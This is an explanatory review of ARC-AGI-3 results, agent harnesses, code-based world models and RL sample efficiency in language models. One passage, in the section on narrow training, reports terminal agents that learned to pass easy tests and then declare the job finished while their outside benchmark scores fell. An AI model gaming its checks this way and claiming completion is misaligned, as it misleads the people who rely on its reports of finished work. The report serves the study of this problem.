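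The baseline h was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize found that a lucky early choice could set this standard, so after the preview it switched to the median person who completed the level. It also began to let very efficient play on one level score slightly above 100%, to make up for a weaker level elsewhere in the game. These changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time, but the new baseline matters more for an agent close to human level. If the second-best person took 40 actions on a level and the median took 60, an agent that takes 60 now scores 100% instead of 44%.

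Even the new baseline is above the level of a typical person, because people who gave up on a level don't affect its median. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

The foundation held a preview contest with three hidden games in the summer of 2025. StochasticGoose, from the AI company Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58%. It used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried those actions, which could lead to a solution by chance. When the full test came out in March 2026, all the leading language models scored below 1%. The two tests used different games, so these results don't show that the small network was better.

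The table gives official scores since then. ARC Prize now reports results with two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness is minimal and the same for every model. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
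| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December scores, which ARC Prize released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

GPT-6 Astra had already passed the human baseline in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider's harness, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The leading models tend either to fail or to work out the rules and then play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected a clear efficiency gap to remain, with AI agents solving games only after much more exploration than people.

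Smaller open systems have improved too. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest, in which entries must run offline on limited hardware, with a score of 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, built on an open Qwen model, that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. The two scores may not be comparable, because the public leaderboard and the final ranking may use different games.

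### How the models learn the rules

The successful agents work in a similar way to EMPA. They write down what they think the rules are, test those rules and use them to plan. They can write the rules as notes or code, whereas EMPA is limited to one language for describing games.

When GPT-6 Astra could keep only written notes, it developed a shorthand for each game. In one game with extending mechanisms, it wrote the three-step plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other notes recorded which cell to click for each control, or the turn number, the player's position and the direction it was facing.

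With tools for running code, the model went further. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes. It then added programs for combat and for the guards' patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that follows this procedure deliberately. It keeps a model of the game as a Python program, checks the program against everything it has observed, rewrites it in a simpler form and plans with it before acting. Suppose the agent has noticed that clicking a red cell turns an arm by 90 degrees. It writes this as a function that takes a screen and an action and returns the next screen, then runs the function on all its recorded moves. If the arm didn't turn on move 12 because a wall was in the way, the function's prediction for that move is wrong,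 and the agent has to add a condition about walls. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the agent can search through thousands of sequences of moves without using any actions in the game.

Like SimPLe and Dreamer, this approach uses more computing so that it needs less real experience. A written program needs far less data than a neural network, though, because a few dozen moves may be enough to rule out almost every simple rule except the correct one. Preferring simple programs matters because a complicated program could reproduce the record by listing every move the agent has made, without predicting anything about the next move.

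Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness that guides existing models through this process without changing their parameters. The model first decides what the objects are and which of their properties matter, then works out how each action changes them and writes that as a program. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the standard harness, and a combination of two Claude models scored 98.98%. Both Schema scores are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

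Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which they can consult after the model's context has filled up. They also draw on the model's earlier training, but everything they learn while playing a game is in those files and the context. WARC learned the rules of these games from recordings of people playing. It stored what it learned in its parameters instead and didn't have to infer the goal.

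Elaborate guidance isn't always necessary. An earlier Tufa Labs entry, The Duck, gave a 27-billion-parameter model a simple way to write and run Python. According to ARC Prize's report on the contest's first milestone, hand-crafted tools made The Duck worse, and the gains came from better models and from giving the model image input.

### What the harness contributes

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which could finish Pokémon FireRed, did badly on small puzzle games, and found two problems in the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the history held at most about 42 screens.

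OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of deleting it. Neither change gave Sol any information about the games, but its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra show an even larger effect. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with reasoning switched off. The runs with the provider's harness also cost less, so extra computing doesn't explain their higher scores.

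*VISTA* (Kaiming He, 2026) describes a harness with a different form of memory. It shows the model images of the game and stores every past image unaltered, so the model can look at any of them again. With the harness, Claude Opus 5's score on the public games rose from 40.68% to 100%, and the model used 57.4% fewer actions than people playing for the first time. VISTA also improved results on three other sets of visual games and puzzles, which suggests that it isn't tailored to ARC-AGI-3. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's best-paper prize with a related method, in which the model uses code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done.

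The foundation had good reasons to distrust harnesses at first. People who know the public games can build their own solutions into the software. The foundation showed this with a harness that scores 100% just by replaying human moves. Researchers at Duke University, including Fox, built a more general harness after seeing three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that harnesses like these mostly reflect the intelligence of the people who designed them.

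This criticism applies much less to the provider's harness. It contains no strategies for these games, and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from the hidden semi-private set. People also remember what they were just thinking, so a model that can do the same is more comparable to them. The code-writing agents, however, have an extra advantage over the human testers, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The public-set results for Schema and VISTA are weaker evidence than the hidden-set results, because their designers could study the public games and the models may have trained on them.

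The standard harness is still useful because it measures whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September also took place with this harness, so it came from the models becoming much better at learning unfamiliar games, not from better memory software.

### What the action count leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 scores only what happens inside the game, so it leaves out the cost of playing. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people around $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

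The comparison also doesn't account for the models' preparation. The foundation believes that developers have trained models, perhaps unintentionally, on many tasks resembling its earlier grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning when nobody had mentioned the code or the name of the test. A developer could likewise generate millions of practice games for ARC-AGI-3. Memorization is unlikely to explain the 99.9% score because the hidden games use unfamiliar mechanics, but practice on similar games could still have helped. Chollet's definition of intelligence would require correcting for both this experience and that of the human players.

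ARC Prize doesn't consider GPT-6 Astra to have reached general intelligence. It cautions that the games have a narrow format and their mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended. Determinism particularly helps an agent that writes its rules as code, because a single wrong prediction shows that a rule is wrong. If a door opens only 70% of the time, the agent needs about 100 tries to estimate that chance to within 9 percentage points. With a closed-ended goal, the agent also gets a clear signal when it has succeeded, which much real work doesn't provide.

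### Games that don't wait

Results from the same year look very different for games that resemble those people play for fun. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) took 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the computer game shop Steam. A language model wrote a simplified version of each game, which people then tested and helped to correct. The process takes about half an hour per game, so the collection can keep growing. Most of the games stay private to prevent models from training on them.

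The study compared 106 people with seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each person played ten games for two minutes each. The models couldn't respond in real time, so the game paused after every second of play. At each pause, the model received recent screenshots and its own notes, and chose actions for the next second in steps of 0.2 seconds. It also received a description of the game, which models don't get in ARC-AGI-3.

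The best model reached 8.5% of the human median, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores for all 100 games and takes the hundredth root. This penalizes failures heavily. Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1% of the human median as 1%, so a model that reached 25% on two thirds of the games and got nowhere on the rest would have a geometric mean of

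25^(2/3) × 1^(1/3) ≈ 8.5%

The models made almost no progress on roughly 30 to 40% of the games. On most of the others, they scored roughly 10 to 30% of the human median. They beat the median on a few easy games where a simple strategy was enough.

The models' slow reactions probably account for some of the gap. A person can see the ball change direction and respond within the same second, while the model has already chosen its moves. But the models were weakest on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game works, so reaction time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

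Part of this finding is now out of date. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games, kept track of them and planned well enough to beat the human baseline, without any description to start from. It is therefore no longer true that models in general lack those abilities. The harness may also have contributed to the poor memory results, since the models had to rely on recent history and a scratchpad, much as they do in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness. A turn-based test can't show whether newer models would also do well when they have to combine these abilities with fast, precise control. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on the same 100 games, with a harness that preserves its reasoning, would help to separate the two.

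### Any popular game in human time

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, and colleagues have argued for a stricter standard. They say a general game player should be able to learn any game in a top-100 chart in about the time a person takes. An agent wouldn't qualify if it played only a few chosen games or needed thousands of hours of practice on each.

Popular games demand longer memory and a wider range of skills than short tests do. The ARC-AGI-3 designers aimed for games that people could solve within about 20 minutes, and the median successful attempt took 8 minutes. A role-playing or strategy game can take dozens of hours, and a player may have to remember something from the first hour in the thirtieth. Popular games also span many genres, so a player needs to be good at shooting, driving and building as well as puzzles.

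Some recent results suggest that language models can play such games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten several, including Pokémon FireRed, which it played from the screen alone, and the card game Slay the Spire. The model also won a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after its training data ended. It therefore could not have memorized guides to the sequel, although much of what people have written about the first game would still apply.

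These successes don't yet meet the standard that Togelius and colleagues set. Pokémon FireRed and Slay the Spire mostly wait for the player to choose, as ARC-AGI-3 does. A list of games that a model has beaten also doesn't show how it would do on a random sample from the charts, or how long it took compared with a new human player. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is unlikely to show whether models meet the standard. According to Faisal, it is due in early 2027 and will concentrate on whether AI can come up with new ideas.

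## Studies of language models as fast learners

GPT-6 Astra learned most of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median person, without any change to its parameters. If a pretrained model can do this, training a separate agent for each task by reinforcement learning (RL) may be unnecessary. Developers also apply RL to language models, mostly on narrow tasks such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. Researchers disagree about how much this training improves a model's abilities on other tasks.

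### Writing a policy instead of training one

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the task's source code, which ARC-AGI-3 does not provide. The model reads the code to learn how actions change the game and what earns reward, then writes a program that chooses actions. It tests the program in the task, looks at what went wrong and revises it, for at most 1,600 episodes. The finished program plays without the language model and receives only the observations an ordinary RL agent would get.

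The programs consist of readable rules. In one StarCraft battle, ranged units retreat when an enemy fighter comes within 2.8 map units and otherwise shoot. In a walking task, the walker fell under an early version of the program because its body got ahead of its supporting leg, so the model lowered a speed threshold in two rules from 0.29 to 0.22.

Zhang and colleagues used 16 tasks: StarCraft battles, cooperative movement, small grid worlds, and simulated landers and walkers. The programs beat a model-free agent on 15 of them. The table shows how many real steps each method took to reach a set standard on five of the tasks.

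| Task | Model-free RL | Model-based RL | Written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |
| Grid world with a key and door | Never | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Lunar lander without wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Two-legged walker | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |
| Two-legged walker, hard course | 666,667 | 566,667 | 59,193 |

Some of these standards are low. For the landers and walkers, the standard was the final score of the weakest of three model-free runs. On the hard walking course, that score was −99, and a fall deducts 100 points, so reaching it quickly means little. DreamerV3 finished ahead of the programs on both walking tasks. The key-and-door result is more convincing because the program solved the task reliably in less than 1/200 of the steps DreamerV3 took.

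The source code mattered less than the study's title suggests. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment, giving the model only a description of each task and its controls. Access to the code improved the final score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. Even without the code, the model's programs beat the model-free agents on 15 of the 16 tasks. Most of the advantage therefore came from the model's prior knowledge and its ability to write and correct programs. The benchmarks have been public for years, so GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included their code, and hiding the files would not remove that knowledge.

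The code helped much more when the agent could not experiment. In a simulated kitchen, the model had to write a program from recordings, few of which showed the whole job completed. Programs written with the source code completed all four chores in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% without it. The recorded rewards showed that something had gone right but not which object was responsible, and the code supplied the missing rule.

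Precise physical control was the main weakness. The rules for balancing a body are hard to write down, even for someone who knows the physics. On nine sets of recordings of simulated running and hopping, the programs averaged 59.9, while conservative Q-learning, an RL method that learns from recorded data, averaged 80.6. With a simulated hand, the programs scored half as much as plain imitation.

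The programs could also fail when the task changed. One program dodged moving obstacles perfectly on an 8-by-8 grid but succeeded only 15% of the time on a smaller grid with random starting positions. The model fixed that program with one revision and no further play. But when it revised a program written for StarCraft battles of 8 units against 9 to handle battles of 27 against 30, the new version never won.

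A pretrained model can therefore replace task-specific RL on many small simulated tasks with compact rules. Zhang and colleagues don't claim this holds everywhere, and they suggest using a written program as a starting point for RL to improve. Their step counts also exclude the compute used by the coding agent.

### How pretraining should count

The step counts also leave out the text GPT-6 Astra had already been trained on. For scale, Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on little text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. By that estimate, Llama 3 was trained on about 110,000 times as many words as a child encounters by that age.

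A language model trains on more words than a child encounters, but the child receives more data if sensory input is counted. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, thirteen years of 14-hour days come to about 300 terabytes, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60. Neither figure measures useful experience, since most of what the eye sends is repetitive and text is a condensed record of what other people worked out. Nobody has a good way to convert time spent seeing into an equivalent number of words read.

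For practical purposes, pretraining is a shared cost, like the meta-training of an agent such as AdA. The experience behind each task is

experience per task = P / N + n

where P is the pretraining experience, N is the number of tasks that benefit from it, and n is the experience on the task itself. Spread over a million tasks, 15 trillion tokens come to 15 million per task. Spread over a billion tasks, they come to 15,000. A person's upbringing works in the same way. It would be odd to charge someone's whole childhood to their first hour of Breakout, because they use it for everything else as well. A fair comparison can leave out both pretraining and upbringing or include both, but it can't charge only one side.

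A model that applies a strategy it has read about isn't showing that it learns quickly, so claims about learning ability need a stricter standard. StarCraft players have discussed retreating between shots and concentrating fire on one enemy online for decades, so GPT-6 Astra probably knew these tactics already. Children seldom encounter a test's content this way before taking it. Testing models on tasks that were invented after their training ended, or kept secret like the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, largely removes this problem.

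### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

After pretraining, developers train language models with RL on tasks where a program can check the result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on some code. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and each attempt i receives a reward r_i of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

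A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose the prompt asks how many whole numbers divide 360, and two of eight attempts give the correct answer, 24. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, including the good steps in a wrong attempt that factorized 360 properly and had an error only in the last line.

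This method uses many samples because each result contains so little information. If the model passes with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at most, when p = 0.5, and only 0.08 bits when p = 0.01, since a failure is then no surprise. The model would need about 12 such attempts to gain 1 bit, and each attempt could be thousands of tokens long. At a 1% success rate, all eight attempts in a group fail 0.99⁸ = 92% of the time. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

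A demonstration contains far more information than a pass-or-fail reward. If the model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a 50% chance on average, the solution carries 1,000 bits, about as much as the results of 12,000 attempts at a 1% success rate. Many of those bits only concern wording, so the comparison exaggerates the practical difference, but the difference helps explain why developers usually train a model to imitate solutions before they start RL.

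### Learning more from each attempt

Sample efficiency has become a practical problem for companies that train agents. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* lists stable, sample-efficient RL among four core problems in building agents that click and type. Many of the remedies recover information that a pass-or-fail reward discards.

One approach is to improve the tasks and their checks. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined a public set of about 15,000 tasks for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. More than 60% had defects, such as tests that a wrong solution could pass. Yao and colleagues removed these and the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, leaving about 3,500. Across models of four sizes, training on this smaller set produced gains that were on average 106% larger on one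 benchmark and 30% larger on another than the gains from training on the full set.

Their recipe, River, can also score individual turns. It subtracts 0.05 from the advantage of any turn that closely repeats an earlier command and gets much the same output. Yao and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for checking their work before finishing, because successful agents tended to do so. Agents then checked more often but did no better. Checking was apparently not a cause of success, so each reward of this kind needs to be tested separately.

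Other methods get something useful out of failures:

- *MURPHY* (2025) lets a model retry a programming problem after seeing the error messages. If the retry works, the failed attempt gets some of the credit for the useful feedback it produced. This raised success rates by up to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, although each training step costs more than with GRPO.
- *CUA-Master* (2026) describes agents that use ordinary computer programs. When one makes a mistake, the system restores the last good state and lets the agent continue from there with a hint, instead of repeating the whole task.
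- *AgentHER* (2026) gives a failed attempt a new goal that it did achieve. An agent that was supposed to find a hotel in Lyon and found one in Paris has produced a good example of finding a hotel in Paris.
- Lian (2026), in *IGSD*, trains search agents with advice from a copy of the model that has hindsight. That copy may prefer a search query that is no better in practice, so the method runs both queries and learns from the advice only if it retrieved more helpful documents.

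*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning for language models discards attempts after one round of updates. Atari agents such as BBF, by contrast, reuse each step hundreds of times. *ROSS* (2026) also reuses a language model's old attempts, but trains on them selectively.

Developers can also make each sample cheaper and faster to collect. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) trained research agents on a stored collection of web pages instead of live web searches. This cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and waiting time per attempt by a factor of 233. When tested on the live web, the agents did at least as well as those trained on it. The method saves money and time but does not improve sample efficiency, because the number of attempts stays the same.

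### When training carries over to other tasks

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) compared RL with imitation on two tasks whose rules changed at test time. In one, the model uses the values of four playing cards to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Face cards counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model follows directions through city streets. The directions used "north" and "east" in training but "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives results for the text versions of both tasks under the changed rules.

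| Task | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards (problems solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Imitation made the models much worse under the new rules, while RL improved them a little. The RL models first needed a round of imitation to learn to answer in the required format. Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues later argued that much of imitation's failure came from using the same instructions throughout training. When they varied the instructions, models trained by imitation also coped with new versions of the rules. Similarly, in CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels corrected the agent's goal.

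Transfer between whole subjects is less consistent. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. RL on other subjects improved a model's mathematics, programming and science, but improving its logic, simulation or tables mostly required training on the same subject. Mathematics, programming and science are the most common subjects in pretraining data, so RL may have been drawing on knowledge from pretraining.

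Training on games can also improve reasoning. In SPIRAL, Bo Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by having it play a very simple form of poker against itself. It improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning, more than a model trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. Liu and colleagues suggest that calculating odds and working through cases are useful both in poker and on the tests. Lanxiang Hu and colleagues found a similar but narrower effect with lmgame-Bench, a set of video games adapted for language models. RL on one game improved performance in other games and on planning problems.

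Even a small change in presentation can limit transfer. Amazon AGI's *Portable Reasoning* describes models that reasoned worse when the same kind of question appeared on a web page and they had to enter the answer in a box, though the intellectual problem was unchanged.

Narrow training can also do harm. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues gave terminal agents partial reward for passing some of a task's tests. Agents that started from a model with a narrow range of skills learned to pass the easy tests and then declare the job finished. Their scores kept rising on the training tasks but fell on outside benchmarks. Agents that had first imitated a wider range of work improved on the benchmarks under the same rewards.

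### New ability or better use of old ability

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only to find solutions it could already produce. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With k attempts, a model that succeeds with probability p solves the problem with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

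Suppose a base model (one that hasn't had RL) has a 10% chance of solving each of 90 problems on each attempt, and no chance of solving another 10. With one attempt per problem, it solves 9 on average. With 256 attempts per problem, it solves virtually all 90. If RL produces a model that always solves 70 of the 100 problems and never solves the rest, the RL model does far better than the base model with one attempt, but worse with 256.

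Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that models trained with RL did better than base models when given one attempt, but that base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. RL had made good answers more common but reduced their variety. Training on answers from a stronger model, by contrast, added solutions that the base model couldn't produce.

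Rulin Shao and colleagues gave even stronger evidence that RL can bring out ability a model already has. They trained a Qwen mathematics model with rewards assigned at random, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from habits the model already had. Random rewards didn't work on most other model families, so results obtained only with Qwen models, including SPIRAL's main results, need checking on other families.

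Others dispute the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the models trained with RL stayed ahead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model with RL for much longer than usual on a wide mix of problems. It learned to solve some puzzles that the base model had failed at every attempt. So RL can extend what a model can do, at least with long and varied training, but a higher score on a single attempt isn't enough to show that it has.

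Work on River supports a position between these two. Yao and colleagues listed 60 basic skills, such as searching files or running tests, and had GPT-5.4 record which ones an agent used on 589 tasks before and after RL. Skills that appeared together before RL tended to appear together afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83. Which tasks used similar skills changed far more, with a correlation of 0.27. They conclude that RL mostly teaches an agent when to use the skills it already has and how to combine them.

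They also tried to predict success from the records. A list of the skills used barely predicted it, scoring about 0.55 where 0.5 is chance. A description of the agent's general behaviour, such as how often it repeated itself, scored 0.74. But the records show only that an agent used a skill, not how well, so RL may have improved the skills themselves without the analysis detecting it.

In the transfer experiments, agents trained on four of eight kinds of terminal task did as well overall on held-out tasks as agents trained on all eight, with no significant loss on the four missing kinds. Two other models imitated equal amounts of work before RL, one narrow and the other varied. They began RL at about the same level, but the model with varied experience was far better afterward. These results fit the explanation that a general habit, such as giving up on an approach that keeps failing, is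 useful in any kind of task, but only if the agent knows another approach.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay "The Era of Experience" that human text can't take AI much further. A model that imitates people inherits their mistakes along with their knowledge. A model trained on the thought of 300 years ago, they write, would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and only contact with the real world could have corrected it.

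"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and that act directly on the world. Their rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. The paper's main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. AlphaProof is impressive evidence for learning from experience, but few real tasks have anything like a proof checker, which is fast, costs little to run and is never wrong.

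Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, which they call the big world hypothesis, so every model of it is an approximation that needs constant updating. The Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they consider synthetic data "a big mistake" for this reason.

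Continual learning can help even in a world that never changes. Suppose a courier can remember only 1,000 of a city's 100,000 streets. A courier who learns a fixed set and stops will always know just 1% of the city. A courier who keeps learning can remember the streets around the current district and replace them after moving on, so almost every street that matters is in memory. Sutton, Anna Koop and Silver demonstrated this in 2007 with a simple simulated world, where an agent that kept adjusting did better than one that settled on the best fixed answer.

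Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This claim goes beyond the published evidence, which mainly shows that the method prevents a different problem, loss of plasticity, in fairly small networks, while Oak Lab is aiming for a trillion parameters.

### The case for pretraining

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts nearly the opposite. Language models acquired general understanding by imitating huge amounts of text, and later training refined it for particular uses. Vedder expects robots to follow the same path, with large-scale imitation followed by RL in conventional simulators.

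In this account, a model that imitates text does better by guessing confidently than by admitting doubt, because a confident guess looks more like the correct answer. RL scores the final result, so it favours models that notice and correct their own errors. Vedder reports that most training compute now goes into RL, so it is not the small finishing step that "refinement" may suggest.

Many of the results above favour this view. Written programs beat RL agents mostly because of what the model already knew, GURU's transfer was best in subjects common in pretraining, and River needed a broad base of skills. *DR Tulu 2* is also evidence against rejecting simulators in general, since agents trained on stored web pages did just as well on the live web. Web search is an easy case, though, because a stored page is identical to the real one, while a simulated floor only approximates a real floor.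 Vedder's plan depends on robots coping with that difference.

These experiments don't test the big world hypothesis directly, because nearly all of them end within hours and freeze the model before the test. A frozen model can still adapt by taking notes, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, and that may be enough for a game that lasts a few minutes. Over years of work, the notes would outgrow what the model can read at once, and it would have to choose what to keep, like the courier. SIMA 2 combines pretraining with its own practice, but its developers decided when that practice started and stopped.
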